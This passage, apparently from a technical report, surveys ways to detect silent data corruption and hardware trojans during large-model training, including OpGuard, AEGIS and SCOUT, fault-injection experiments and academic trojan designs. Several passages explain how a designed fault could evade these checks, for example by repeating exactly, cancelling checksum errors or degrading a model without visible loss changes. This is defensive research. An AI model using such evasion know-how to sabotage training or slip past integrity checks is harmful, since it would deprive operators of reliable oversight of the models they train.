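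OpGuard, also in use at ByteDance, began as a tool for finding software bugs. It records a fingerprint of the data before and after each operation in the model, such as an attention block or a normalisation. Engineers compare the fingerprints from a suspect run with those from a reference run, and the first mismatch shows where the two diverged. Zhou and colleagues argue against the common practice of accepting approximate matches, because a difference of one in ten thousand may be harmless in one place and a sign of a serious bug in another. Exact comparison also leaves no tolerance within which a saboteur could keep errors hidden.

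One of the failures OpGuard diagnosed came from hardware. A single wrong bit sent a token (a piece of text) to the wrong group of specialised sub-networks. The error became visible about 30 operations later, when the sizes of two arrays did not match. Manual diagnosis had taken 14 days, while OpGuard took about half an hour.

OpGuard has an advantage over SDCHunter when a fault does not recur. If the software recorded fingerprints during the original run, the evidence already exists, and the suspect run need not be reproducible. But detailed recording slows training by 25 to 45% in the usual debugging mode and by 80% or more with full coverage, so no one would leave either on for months.

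A lighter mode runs continuously beside production jobs and checks data only where machines exchange it, adding about 1% overhead or less. Its detection does not depend on a symptom or on the size of the error. Zhou and colleagues report that OpGuard found 21 machines with silent corruption during training, all of which had passed the vendor's health checks. These checks at exchange points would still miss an error that does not reach the exchanged data.

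At ByteDance, a failure appeared in a run on 1,024 machines but not in a replay on 512, because the faulty machine was not included. Zhou and colleagues conclude that a clean replay on fewer machines does not prove that a problem is absent.

Teams have also reportedly used OpGuard to validate training across different kinds of hardware, including GPUs and NPUs (another type of AI accelerator). A chip from another designer is unlikely to contain the same trojan, so it could serve as an independent reference for detecting trojans. However, getting different chips to agree bit for bit is difficult and would probably require both to run slower routines that round identically.

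### AEGIS: checking the arithmetic itself

SDCHunter and OpGuard check results against a second computation. AEGIS, built by Lei and colleagues, also uses checksum tests, which rely on algebra instead. Suppose a GPU multiplies matrix *A*, with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), by matrix *B*, with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product *AB* has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), which add up to 41 and 93. We can get the same totals without using the product. Adding across each row of *B* gives 11 and 15, and multiplying *A* by this column gives 1×11 + 2×15 = 41 and 3×11 + 4×15 = 93.

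This is the identity *A*(*B***1**) = (*AB*)**1**, where **1** is a column of ones. If the GPU had returned 54 instead of 50, the second row of the product would add up to 97, and the mismatch with 93 would reveal the error and the row containing it. For matrices with a thousand rows and columns, the product takes a billion multiplications and the check takes only about a million.

#### Rounding in low precision

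In bfloat16, rounding alone can break the identity. Suppose a row of *A* is (31, 41) and *B* is as before. The exact results for this row are 442 and 514. Between 512 and 1,024, bfloat16 stores only multiples of 4, so 514 becomes 512. The row now adds up to 954, while the other side of the identity gives 31×11 + 41×15 = 956, so the totals differ by 2 even though the hardware is healthy. A real error of that size would look the same, and in a large matrix thousands of small rounding errors add up. A tolerance loose enough to avoid constant false alarms would therefore miss real errors.

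The GPU's matrix units take bfloat16 inputs and produce bfloat16 outputs, but they add up the products in a 32-bit format and round only at the end. AEGIS's remedy is to calculate its row totals from the 32-bit values before this final rounding. In the example it would add 442 and 514 and get 956, which matches. In tests with injected errors, the errors had to be about ten thousand times larger for checksums taken after the rounding to detect them as reliably. In production, the 32-bit version found every corruption that Lei and colleagues located with checksums. However, it does not check the final rounding or anything that happens to the data afterward.

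AEGIS uses a related check for attention. Each word's attention weights over the other words add up to 1, so when training passes gradients back through this step, the totals before and after must be equal. Comparing the two sets of totals takes very little compute and checks several operations at once.

#### Work that training repeats anyway

Training a large model takes so much memory that the software often discards intermediate results and recomputes them when it needs them for the gradient. AEGIS takes a fingerprint of the results each time. In deterministic training the two fingerprints must be identical, so any difference means an error. Training already does most of the computation this check needs, because it recomputes the results anyway. The check also covers routines, such as normalisation, that have no convenient mathematical identity to test against.

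The method detected one fault that error-correcting memory should have caught but did not report. A GPU stored a number during the first computation, and one bit had changed when it read the number back, so the fingerprints differed. The method would presumably also catch a Rowhammer attack that flipped a bit in such a stored value.

#### What AEGIS found

AEGIS ran for 35 million GPU-hours in production, slowed training by 0.86%, and identified 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs. Repeated computations caught 12 of the incidents, and checksums, together with a related warning system, caught the other six. The checksums caught fewer partly because AEGIS applied them to only a fraction of the matrix multiplications to limit overhead.

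Only three of the 18 incidents caused an observable training failure, such as a loss that was no longer a number. The other 15 set off no alarm in the training software. A cluster of 10,000 GPUs would take about five months to run 35 million GPU-hours, with an incident roughly every eight days but a visible failure only every seven weeks. Meta also noticed a failure about every eight days while training Llama 3, on more GPUs. The fleets and their screening differ too much for a close comparison, but it seems likely that Meta missed some corruption.

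Thirteen of the incidents occurred in the first half of the deployment and five in the second. Lei and colleagues attribute the decline to removing faulty GPUs.

Lei and colleagues also looked for faults that AEGIS had missed. They periodically replayed whole training tasks and investigated crashes and other unexpected failures. They found one more faulty GPU, which had made its error outside the main body of the model, where AEGIS had no checks. They say they can't rule out others. This search was better at finding disruptive or erratic faults than faults that silently gave the same wrong answer every time.

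False alarms were rare. The warning system, which flags GPUs whose checksum differences are very different from those of their peers, gave 21 warnings. Eleven came from GPUs with reproducible faults and six from the GPU mentioned earlier, whose fault engineers could not reproduce offline. Three came early in training, when the numbers are still unusual. AEGIS also caught a bug in the training software that made a routine write data in the wrong place.

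#### Errors that repeat exactly

AEGIS checks correctness directly, so it doesn't need a visible symptom. For the computations it repeats, the size of the error doesn't matter. The checksums need a threshold because even 32-bit arithmetic has some rounding noise, but that threshold is far below any error that would show in the loss. AEGIS therefore looks like the best defence against a benign-looking fault, although a particular kind of deliberate fault could get past it.

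The two computations that AEGIS compares usually run on the same GPU. If a fault depends only on the input numbers, the GPU will produce the same error twice and the fingerprints will match. Accidental faults tend to be less consistent. In every incident that Lei and colleagues observed, the same computation on the same faulty hardware was sometimes right and sometimes wrong. A trojan triggered by its inputs would probably produce errors more consistently than a worn transistor.

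The checksum should catch such a fault, because it tests the product against different arithmetic. But a mismatch can also come from rounding noise, so AEGIS repeats the suspicious part of the computation when the GPU is idle and reports an error only if the repeated result differs. AEGIS adds no communication between GPUs for this, so the repeat evidently runs on the same GPU. A fault that repeats exactly would give the same result again, and AEGIS would dismiss the mismatch as noise. The separate warning system might still detect the fault, but it reacts only to enormous deviations, such as a margin of a million times.

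An operator worried about sabotage could repeat the computation on a CPU or another make of accelerator instead. This would take little extra work, because AEGIS already saves the suspicious row and the inputs needed to repeat it. Engineers could then look for differences too large for rounding to explain. For a trojan present in every GPU, this is more promising than comparing GPUs with each other, because AEGIS raises the first alarm with an algebraic check that doesn't need a healthy GPU.

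A saboteur could also try to make errors that cancel out. In the first example, if the GPU returned 39 and 54 instead of 43 and 50, the second row would still add up to 93. The fingerprints have a similar gap because they combine values with XOR, and flipping the same bit in two values leaves the result unchanged. Random defects would rarely produce such pairs, but someone designing a fault might arrange them. On the GPU whose execution unit 94 was faulty, the errors came in clusters of four neighbouring values, so one unit can evidently affect several nearby values. Checking columns as well as rows makes cancellation harder, and AEGIS does this for one of its three kinds of matrix multiplication. Using secret random weights in place of the ones would make it harder still.

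### SCOUT: a vote among GPUs

*SCOUT* (Wang, 2026) proposes regularly comparing GPUs that hold the same part of the model. Between two training steps, one GPU sends its peers an input it recently processed and the state of its random-number generator. They all compute the same layer, forwards and backwards, and exchange hashes of their results. If more than half agree, SCOUT reports any GPU that differs. With only two GPUs, it can detect a disagreement but can't identify which is wrong. This is rarely a limitation in large runs. Llama 3's largest model, for example, was trained with 128 GPUs holding each part.

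SCOUT adds little training time because it checks only one layer at a time. For a model with 50 layers, checking one layer every 20 steps with three versions of the input takes about 3/(20 × 50) of the training time, or 0.3%. The three versions can be the original input and the same input scaled by 0.1 and by 10, which makes the check more likely to trigger a fault that appears only in certain numerical ranges.

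SCOUT runs on a schedule and compares exact results, so it can catch faults that are small or have no visible effect. If the peer GPUs are healthy, it can also catch an error that one GPU repeats exactly, which AEGIS might dismiss. A trojan could not easily evade SCOUT by staying inactive during the check, because the check uses the same routines and kind of data as training. SCOUT could still miss a trojan whose trigger is too rare to appear in the sampled inputs.

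A common-mode fault defeats the vote, as Wang acknowledges, because SCOUT takes the majority's answer as correct. SCOUT also has no production record yet. Wang tested it on 16 GPUs with software-injected errors, so the results show that the voting works but not how many real faults it would find.

### Rollback needs a date

Even after engineers find the faulty GPU, its errors may remain in the model. Rolling back to a checkpoint removes them only if the checkpoint predates the first error, so the engineers need to know when the corruption began.

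The loss curve gives that date late. Zheng and colleagues recorded both the loss and the underlying numbers on GPUs with known faults, and the first wrong numbers appeared well before the loss changed. A checkpoint from shortly before a spike may therefore already be corrupted. Their estimates show how the problem grows as visible errors become rarer:

| Chance of a visible error per step | Steps before one appears | Corrupted checkpoints | Cost of retraining | Cost of finding the GPU |
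|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | about 1 | at most 1 | 0.011% | 0.029% |
| 10% | about 10 | at most 1 | 0.020% | 0.29% |
| 1% | about 100 | about 1 | 0.110% | 2.90% |
| 0.1% | about 1,000 | 1 or more | 1.510% | 29.0% |
| 0.01% | about 10,000 | 10 or more | 1.510% | 290% |

Both computing figures are shares of the total needed for the full training run, and the last column applies when engineers search only by repeated software replay. Finding the GPU takes almost no computing when every step shows the error, but nearly three times as much as the training itself when only one step in ten thousand does. In that second case, at least ten checkpoints are also corrupted.

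Zheng and colleagues call the estimates optimistic, and the last figure in the retraining column looks too low. In the first three rows, each extra step adds about 0.001% to the overhead, so 10,000 steps should add around 10%. The table lists 1.51%, the same as for 1,000 steps.

These figures concern errors that eventually show in the loss curve. Engineers have no reason to roll back for a benign-looking fault that never shows there. If a later test happens to expose it, they may learn which GPU was faulty but not when the fault began. If it was active from the first step, every checkpoint contains its errors.

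When AEGIS's direct checks confirm an error, it reports the error during the run, and training can restart from the previous checkpoint. But because it samples some computations, the first error it detects isn't always the first the GPU made. The GPUs in its record repeated their errors at intervals ranging from seconds to days.

SCOUT goes further by certifying checkpoints. In models with specialised sub-networks, the amount of text that reaches each sub-network varies, and some faults may appear only with particular amounts, so SCOUT tests a list of representative cases. It saves a candidate checkpoint after one complete clean pass through the list and treats it as verified only after a second. The second pass is needed because a fault might corrupt the model just after SCOUT has tested the case that would expose it. For models without such sub-networks, a single clean check certifies the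 checkpoints that follow. This certification is weaker because the check may have covered only one layer.

An attacker who only wants to cause delay might not bother to make the fault look benign. By Zheng and colleagues' figures, a fault that causes an occasional, irregular loss spike wastes far more computing on diagnosis than on retraining. ByteDance's engineers saw the spikes in their ten runs but still needed several restarts before they suspected the hardware.

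## Experiments with accidental faults in language-model training

To find out how much corruption goes unnoticed in a loss curve, researchers need two training runs that differ only in the fault. No operator trains a large model twice for that purpose, so several groups have made the comparison on a smaller scale. Some used machines with known defects, and others corrupted numbers on healthy chips. Each group could compare the faulty run with a clean copy, which an operator doesn't have.

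### Defective machines and imitated defects

For *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, a team from Harvard and Amazon obtained 15 defective nodes (servers with several accelerators each) that had failed a cloud provider's stress tests. The team paired each with a healthy node and trained identical models on both. The training was deterministic, so any difference between the two came from the defect. Some of the defective nodes had begun to fail only after a period of use in training.

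These nodes make real errors, but researchers can't choose where or when the errors occur. The other studies gave up some realism to gain that control. Altenbernd and colleagues flipped chosen bits in the inputs of a GPU's matrix-multiplication instructions and restored them immediately afterwards, so that only that one calculation was wrong. They trained models of 60 million to 1.3 billion parameters on a single GPU.

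*LLM-PRISM* (Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2026) simulated permanent defects in the circuit design of NVIDIA's H100 GPU, recorded more than 6,000 of the resulting error patterns, and replayed them in software while training two small GPT-2 models. It completed 7,664 training runs, each on 16 GPUs with one treated as faulty. *TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) corrupted the outputs of individual parts of a model, flipping four random bits in each affected number, to see which parts are most sensitive.

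The gate-level simulation by Tung and colleagues gives some idea of how realistic these imitations are. It took more than three million simulator hours and produced about 25,000 cases of silent corruption. Single-bit errors made up less than 40% of the bit-flip errors, whereas an earlier study of CPUs had reported 72 to 98%. Zeros were also common in the simulation, but neither Altenbernd's nor Xia's team injected them. The errors came in regular patterns, often repeating at every eighth or sixteenth result. Defects in scheduling circuits commonly corrupted 20 to 75% of a processing block's output, while defects in arithmetic units corrupted much less. An experiment with single flipped bits is therefore good for comparing one bit with another, but it probably understates the effect of a typical defect.

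### Large errors and small changes in the gradient

Errors on the defective nodes were rare but could be very large. At the worst moments, the corrupted numbers on several nodes were off by more than 100 times their correct value on average. On the node with the highest error rate, 2.9% of the numbers that the attention routine produced in the forward pass (the part of a training step that makes the predictions) were wrong. On all but two nodes, the share was below one in 60,000, and three nodes made no errors in this experiment. Errors tended to come in bursts, with long error-free stretches between them.

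The team then measured how much of this reached the gradient. After each step, it compared the gradient *g′* from the defective node with the correct gradient *g* by calculating the relative error, ‖*g′* − *g*‖ / ‖*g*‖. It then copied the healthy node's parameters to the defective one so that errors could not build up from step to step. The largest relative error on any node was 5.1%, and the error stayed below 2% on 12 of the 15 nodes.

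Logging only the gradient norm would reveal even less. An error unrelated to the gradient would be nearly perpendicular to it, because the gradient has billions of entries. An error 5.1% the size of the gradient would therefore multiply the norm by about √(1 + 0.051²), an increase of about 0.13%. In ordinary training, the norm changes by far more than that from one step to the next.

Each of these nodes also did all the computing for its model. In a large cluster, averaging would dilute the errors.

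The measurements can also understate the errors. Comparing results after every part of the model slows the accelerators, and defects show up less on a lightly loaded chip. One node made almost no errors in 4,000 steps with these frequent comparisons, but its gradient was wrong at every step when the team compared results only once per step.

### What reached the loss

The team let the errors accumulate while training models with eight billion parameters for 2,500 steps of pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from general text. On all 15 faulty nodes, the loss stayed practically identical to the healthy node's, but the weights moved steadily away from those of the healthy copy. One node made no errors until step 450, after which its weights diverged as the others had.

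The weights drifted at similar rates on most nodes, even though some nodes made millions of times more errors than others. A tiny disturbance is enough to put training on a slightly different path, and ordinary training then widens the gap. The amount of drift is therefore a poor indicator of how much corruption occurred or whether the model is any worse.

Altenbernd and colleagues tested how large an error had to be to affect the loss. They trained a 60-million-parameter model for 1,000 steps, with faults in about one step in ten. Fault-free runs from ten random starting points gave a loss of 4.30 ± 0.006, so the researchers looked for results outside that range. Flipping the sign bit or any of the seven fraction bits of a bfloat16 number had no measurable effect, but flipping some, but not all, of the eight exponent bits did.

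Flipping an exponent bit multiplies the number by a power of two if the bit was 0, and divides by the same power if it was 1. For the lowest exponent bit the factor is 2, and each higher bit squares the factor of the one before:

| Exponent bit | Factor | Effect on the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 2 | none measurable |
| 2nd | 4 | none measurable |
| 3rd | 16 | none measurable |
| 4th | 256 | above normal variation |
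| 5th | 65,536 | above normal variation |
| 6th | about 4 × 10^9 | NaN |
| 7th | about 2 × 10^19 | NaN |
| Highest | about 3 × 10^38 | NaN |

Making numbers sixteen times too large in one step out of ten had no visible effect on the loss. The fault affected only a small part of the GPU, so most of the arithmetic in those steps was still correct. But in every run the weights differed from those of the fault-free copy. Tung and colleagues found that real defects corrupt fraction bits more often than exponent bits, so a large share of real errors probably falls in the part of the table where the loss was not visibly affected, or below it.

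Tyagi and colleagues measured the finished models by perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the loss and can be read as the number of words the model is choosing between. Without faults, GPT-2 Small reached a perplexity of 28.54. Repeated fault-free runs varied by up to 1%, so they counted a model as changed only if its perplexity differed by more than 1%, or about 0.01 in the loss.

| Number format (GPT-2 Small) | Within 1% of normal | Changed | Crashed |
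|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 | 72% | 11.0% | 16.7% |
| bfloat16 | 67% | 6.3% | 26.9% |
| FP8 | 58% | 0.5% | 41.9% |

FP16 and FP8 are other low-precision formats, with 16 and 8 bits. The middle column matters most for silent faults, because a crash is impossible to overlook. Many of the runs in that column also showed some warning sign. In FP16, the loss became NaN or infinite at some point in 14.6% of runs, and roughly 60% of those runs still finished, but with a worse model. They account for about nine of the eleven percentage points in the middle column. The other 2% or so of FP16 runs ended measurably worse without the loss ever becoming NaN or infinite.

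Tyagi and colleagues use the term "silent degradation" for one version of this, in which the loss stays finite and the run finishes, but the loss settles above its fault-free level. The gap is easy to see in their plots because they include the fault-free curve. An operator training a new model would see only the curve from the faulty run and would have no particular reason to think the loss should be lower.

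In another pattern, gradual drift, the loss looks the same as in the fault-free run, but the weights move away from that run's weights. Models with this drift had near-normal perplexity but scored lower on two language tests, one on filling gaps in children's stories and one on working out what a pronoun refers to. The team ran these tests only on the larger model, GPT-2 Medium. Even that model is small for these tests, so it is hard to say how much a modest drop in score means. Still, this is the best evidence that a fault can make a model worse without showing in the loss.

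### Large spikes and lasting damage

Operators watch for spikes in the loss because they assume that the faults that disturb it most also do the most harm. Xia and colleagues tested this assumption in models with 124 and 135 million parameters. They injected faults in 1% of steps, corrupting 100,000 numbers each time, and measured the largest gap between the faulty and clean loss curves and the gap at the end of training.

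Faults in the parts of the model that transform each word's representation caused big jumps in the loss, which faded over later clean updates. Faults in the queries and keys caused only modest jumps but left the largest gap at the end. The model compares a query from each word with keys from the others and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, which set how much attention each word gives the others. This conversion limits how large the error can look in later results, so neither their size nor the loss reveals it. The model still attends to the wrong words, however, and learns from that mistake.

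Simple monitors did little to limit the damage from such faults. In a second experiment, Xia and colleagues injected a fault at nearly every step while training models with 0.6 and 1.0 billion parameters. When each fault corrupted only ten numbers, the larger model's final loss was 0.0172 higher than in the clean run. Neither a loss-spike monitor nor a check for NaN and infinity reduced this gap.

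The excess loss of 0.0172 raised the perplexity by about 4. Together these figures imply a perplexity of around 230, so the models had barely begun to learn. It is unclear whether a fault that starts later, in a nearly finished model, would leave a gap of the same size.

### What reached the gradient norm

In Altenbernd and colleagues' experiments, the gradient norm stayed near 2 in most runs, though it might be expected to catch faults that the loss misses, since corrupted gradients are what spoil the model. Faults injected in the forward pass did not change it noticeably, while faults in the backward pass, which computes the gradient, could raise it to anything from 100 to 10^19, or to infinity. When a forward-pass fault did leave a clear sign, it was in the attention scores, which jumped to between 3,000 and 3 × 10^20, but presumably few operators log these scores.

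To keep updates stable, training software usually caps the gradient norm at some limit τ by multiplying the whole gradient by τ/‖*g*‖ whenever the norm is too large. If ‖*g*‖ is infinite, this factor is zero, and the software discards the entire gradient for that step. One faulty GPU in a large cluster could therefore waste a step of work by thousands of healthy ones. The optimizer then updates the model using only the momentum of earlier gradients. Anyone who logs the norm before the cap could easily detect this, because the logged value would be infinite, whereas the norm after the cap would be zero.

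The studies disagree about faults in the forward pass. Altenbernd and colleagues found that almost all faults with a measurable effect on the final loss were in the backward pass. Tyagi and colleagues found that forward faults were among the most destructive, with crash rates of around 60% at high fault rates, while faults in the weight gradients mostly corrected themselves. A plausible explanation for Tyagi's result is that weight gradients are averaged over all 16 GPUs and smoothed by the optimizer over several steps, whereas a forward error on one GPU spreads through that GPU's own computation before any averaging. The studies probably disagree because their faults differed in size. Tyagi's team replayed whole patches of corrupted numbers, while Altenbernd's flipped one bit at a time in one narrow slice of the GPU.

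The gradient norm is an awkward signal for monitoring because it responds well to large errors in the backward pass but poorly to the forward-pass errors that may do most of the harm.

### How often, how early, and in which run

The fault rate mattered more than almost any other factor. Altenbernd and colleagues varied how often one damaging fault occurred while training a 60-million-parameter model. When the fault occurred at every step, the model ended with a loss of 7.38. The loss was 4.77 with a fault at one step in ten, 4.33 at one in a hundred, and 4.30 at one in a thousand, the same as without faults. Tyagi and colleagues found a similar threshold. Faults in up to 1% of steps left the perplexity indistinguishable from normal, and damage appeared from 5% upwards. They also found that faults that began early in training did more harm than later ones.

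In a follow-up, Amazon researchers trained on 12 defective nodes with different training settings. With ordinary settings, even the worst node finished with a loss 0.17% above the healthy node's. With a learning rate (the size of each update) ten times higher, training diverged on one node and several others finished clearly worse. When all nodes started from a checkpoint saved on a healthy machine after the early, unstable phase, the gap from the healthy node was at most 0.05%, even at the high learning rate.

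The aggressive settings also caused some loss spikes on the healthy node. An engineer who saw more spikes on a defective node could therefore reasonably blame the learning rate and lower it, which would reduce the spikes but leave the defective node in service.

Another of the 12 nodes made no errors while training the standard model. It made some errors with a wider model, and with an even wider one, the loss rose and then became NaN. The node would have passed a test run with a small model.

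*Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* reports complete failure only in fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model for a specific task. On two of six question-answering tasks, a seven-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on Node 6 ended with an accuracy of zero, compared with about 91% and 87% for copies trained on healthy hardware. On one of those two tasks, the loss had spiked near the end of the run, too late for training to recover. On two other nodes, the loss spiked in the middle of the same task, and the finished models were fine.

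This failure was visible. An operator who saw the spike could have restored a checkpoint, and anyone who tested the model would have noticed that it answered nothing correctly.

### Detectors tested on these faults

The Harvard and Amazon team ran checksum tests on the defective nodes, but the tests flagged errors often on only one node out of 15. The team suggests that the errors may have been too small to exceed the rounding tolerance, that they may have occurred outside matrix multiplication, or that the extra work may have changed the load on the chip and made errors rarer. The team ran the tests with 32-bit numbers because the tolerance it used gave false alarms in bfloat16. A defect can behave differently in the two formats, so the experiment doesn't quite test the errors that the nodes had made earlier. ByteDance later used checksums successfully in production, which shows that checksums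 can work when rounding is handled more carefully.

Altenbernd and colleagues built a detector that measures how far each step actually moves the parameters. If this quantity jumps, the software computes the step again. They tested it on their most damaging faults, about one every hundred steps for 10,000 steps:

| Model size | Loss without faults | With faults | With faults and recomputation |
|---|---|---|---|
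| 60 million | 3.50 | 3.61 | 3.50 |
| 350 million | 3.25 | 3.37 | 3.25 |
| 1.3 billion | 3.26 | 3.34 | 3.26 |

Without the detector, the faults set training back by the equivalent of 3,000 to 4,000 steps, or 30 to 40 steps per fault. The detector eliminated this setback but slowed training by about 1%. The researchers switched the fault off during the recomputation, which made the test easier to pass.

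The method is designed to ignore harmless noise and react only to harmful updates. Xia and colleagues tested their own version on their smaller, more frequent faults. When each fault corrupted ten numbers, this version cut the excess loss by about 40% and slowed training by 11 to 12%. The harm from many updates, each too small to trigger the detector, evidently accumulated.

Xia and colleagues' system, TrainSDC, computes the queries and keys twice and compares the results. For the rest of the forward pass, it compares how much each layer changes the size of its input on different GPUs. It detected every fault in the queries and keys. Across all forward-pass faults, it detected 71% on one model and 63% on the other, but only 43% and 41% of those that corrupted ten numbers. It gave one false alarm in 1,628 clean steps.

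Xia and colleagues use no detector in the backward pass. They rely instead on the pattern in the table of exponent bits, where a flip from 0 to 1 enlarges a number and a flip from 1 to 0 shrinks it. Gradients are usually very small, so their exponents have more zeros in the positions that matter. The software therefore multiplies the loss by 2^15 before the backward pass and divides the gradients by 2^15 before using them. While the gradients are scaled up, a random flip is more likely to shrink one than to enlarge it, and a gradient that is too small does little harm.

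TrainSDC missed more than half of the smallest forward faults, but the models it protected finished with a loss within 0.00004 of the clean loss. This is some of the better evidence that most undetected faults have little effect, at least when they occur at random.

### As different as two random seeds

These experiments suggest that monitoring the loss and the gradient norm is close to useless against small faults. Fifteen defective nodes had normal loss curves, and flipped bits that multiplied numbers by 16 went unnoticed. In ByteDance's results, such monitoring also missed most of the defective GPUs.

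The more reassuring reading is that the loss shows nothing because the model is nearly as good as it would have been anyway. To test this, the Harvard and Amazon team fine-tuned a model on a healthy node with a different random seed, which changes the order of the training examples. It then counted how many answers differed from those of the original healthy model, and did the same for the models from the defective nodes:

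| Task | Answers changed by a new seed | Most answers changed on any defective node |
|---|---|---|
| CosmosQA | 6.7% | 6.2% |
| MathQA | 56.8% | 42.2% |
| ScienceQA | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| OpenbookQA | 18.7% | 17.4% |
| BoolQ | 5.3% | 4.1% |
| RACE | 10.0% | 7.0% |

The last column leaves out Node 6's two failed runs. The team concludes that the defects changed no more answers than a new seed did, which is true for five of the six tasks. On ScienceQA, six nodes changed more answers than the new seed, although all six models were slightly more accurate than the healthy one. The comparison also used only one alternative seed, and several more would have shown the normal range better.

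On OpenbookQA, the training loss on every defective node was identical to the healthy node's, but up to one answer in six changed. Accuracy hardly suffered, ranging from 83.4% to 87.1% on the defective nodes, against 83.8% on the healthy one.

Most accidental faults seem to do little harm to the trained model. Between 57 and 76% of Tyagi and colleagues' runs ended within normal variation, and the defective nodes mostly produced acceptable models. Crashes and large spikes do serious damage, but monitoring catches them. Silent degradation and lower test scores after gradual drift were uncommon or small in these experiments, but a normal loss curve does not rule them out.

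All the models were also small or briefly trained by current standards. The largest had eight billion parameters and was pre-trained for 2,500 steps, whereas a real run can take a hundred times as many, on thousands of chips. More errors can accumulate over a longer run, but using more chips reduces each error's influence, and the experiments don't show which effect is stronger.

### Faults that somebody chose

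A random defect corrupts whatever data happens to pass through it. Averages over thousands of such defects show operators what to expect from accidental faults, but they put no upper limit on the damage a designed fault could do. Even the random faults varied widely in their effects. In Tyagi and colleagues' FP16 runs with a fault at every step, the median perplexity was 28.58, which is close to normal, but one run in twenty reached 192 or worse.

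The experiments still suggest that a saboteur who wants general degradation would find it difficult to cause harm without being noticed. Most faults that were rare or small enough to escape notice were also too rare or small to do harm, and the most harmful ones tended to produce NaNs and spikes. A narrower range of faults make the model worse while the loss looks plausible, as in the 2% of FP16 runs that degraded without any NaN. Accidental faults occasionally have this effect, but someone designing a fault could simulate many candidates first, much as Tyagi and colleagues did, and keep only the ones that do. We can't tell from these experiments how reliably such a fault would carry over from a small simulated run to a real one.

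The hardware also limits what a saboteur can target. Xia and colleagues found that faults in the queries and keys did the most lasting damage, but a multiplier receives only numbers, with nothing to indicate which part of the model they belong to. Altenbernd and colleagues moved one fault across all 32 lanes of a processing block and across different blocks, and the damage hardly varied. A fault's physical position therefore seems to matter little, at least for the kind they tested. Its effect depends on which bit it changes and which routine is running. A trojan's designer can easily choose the bit, but would need extra circuitry, or help from software, to detect which routine is running.

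Some of the protective effects depend on errors being random. Scaling the gradients by 2^15 makes a random bit flip less likely to do harm, but a designed fault need not flip bits at random. Computing the queries and keys twice, like AEGIS's repeated computations, misses a fault that depends only on the input.

The comparison with a random seed has a similar weakness. It counts only how many answers changed. Random changes tend to leave a model about as good as before, but the table would look the same if as many answers had changed in a direction someone wanted. None of these studies tested whether errors this small could steer a model towards a particular behaviour. They measured loss, perplexity and accuracy on general tasks, and a model with one planted weakness could score normally on all of them.

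The study included the 15 defective nodes only because the provider's tests had already caught them. Its results therefore describe defects that screening finds, and the sample would not have included a fault designed to pass those tests.

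## Experiments with hardware faults built to pass tests

Chip-security researchers have been building faults that pass tests for well over a decade, mostly because they had no real ones to study. *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues, 2013) noted that nobody had yet found a hardware trojan in the wild and that every known example came from academia. The researchers also choose the tests their faults have to pass, usually factory tests or checks on a chip's design, so each result depends partly on that choice. None of the published experiments seems to have used the tests that Meta or ByteDance run on their fleets.

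### A self-test with a fixed answer

Chip makers add small amounts of impurities to silicon, a process called doping, to set how each transistor conducts. Becker and colleagues changed the doping of some transistors in a random-number generator based on the one in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors. The output still looked random but had far fewer possible values, so someone who knew about the change could guess encryption keys generated from it.

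The altered design passed the chip's built-in self-test, which sends a fixed input through the circuit, condenses the output into a short checksum and compares that with a stored reference. It also passed a suite of statistical tests from NIST that checks whether numbers look random, even when the generator had only 32 random bits left. Those bits allow about 4.3 billion possibilities, few enough for a computer to try them all.

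A checksum is shorter than the output it summarises, so many different outputs share the same checksum. Dubrova, Näslund and colleagues (2015), in *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST*, attribute the self-test's failure to this overlap, called aliasing. With a 32-bit checksum, a random defect would produce the right checksum by chance about once in 4.3 billion cases. Any factory would accept those odds, but they offer little protection against an attacker who knows the test in advance and can choose among many possible changes. Testers could remove much of that advantage by picking an input only after the chip has been made, and the varying seeds in Meta's Ripple tests probably help for the same reason.

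Becker and colleagues conclude that built-in self-tests are good at detecting defects but not trojans. They also think an attacker's main practical difficulty would be learning the chip's design and test procedure.

This example is very different from a data-centre accelerator. For security reasons, engineers could check this part of the chip only through its self-test, but anyone who uses a GPU can send its multipliers any numbers and compare the results with the correct answers.

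### An analogue trojan from the foundry

Most chip companies pay another firm, the foundry, to manufacture their designs, and rely on tests of the finished chips to catch accidental or intentional errors. In *A2*, Yang, Hicks and colleagues (2016) at the University of Michigan argue that these tests leave room for malicious changes at the foundry, because an attacker can pick a trigger that the tests are unlikely to include. Their backdoor was an analogue trojan, which works with continuous voltages instead of ones and zeros. Communications of the ACM reported that the team built it into a chip, and that the danger had previously been theoretical.

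In the slides for their talk, Yang and colleagues at Michigan describe a trade-off in earlier trojans. A trojan with enough extra logic to stay hidden during tests is large, so visual inspection or power measurements may reveal it. A small trojan without that logic is always active, so engineers can find it by running or analysing the circuit. The team set out to build one that was both small and dormant.

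Only the hiding method is relevant to silent data corruption. The payload was a backdoor, a hidden way for an attacker to gain access, so it caused no multiplication errors for an arithmetic test to find.

### Faults that look like marginal timing

A signal has to pass through a chain of logic gates before the next clock tick. If it arrives late, the circuit stores the old value without reporting an error. A chip with little time to spare on one of these chains may compute correctly at one voltage or temperature and wrongly at another. Many of the accidental faults in fleets behave like this.

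*A Design Methodology for Stealthy Parametric Trojans* (Ghandali, Becker and colleagues, 2016) describes a 32-bit multiplier deliberately built with a similar weakness. The team altered the properties of existing transistors and added no circuitry. The multiplier gives wrong answers only for rare combinations of inputs, and they tuned it to make as few errors as possible on random test inputs. To an engineer, it would look much like the Meta core that failed on only some powers of 1.1.

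This experiment is one of the more relevant ones because multipliers do much of an accelerator's computation, although the fault was intended to break cryptography. Large-model training mostly multiplies 16-bit numbers. A multiplier could run through all 2^32 (about 4.3 billion) pairs of 16-bit inputs in seconds, which would catch any fault that depends only on the current pair. But whether a signal arrives late also depends on the values the circuit held just before, so a complete test for timing faults would have to cover every pair following every other pair. Those 2^64 combinations would take nearly 600 years at a billion a second.

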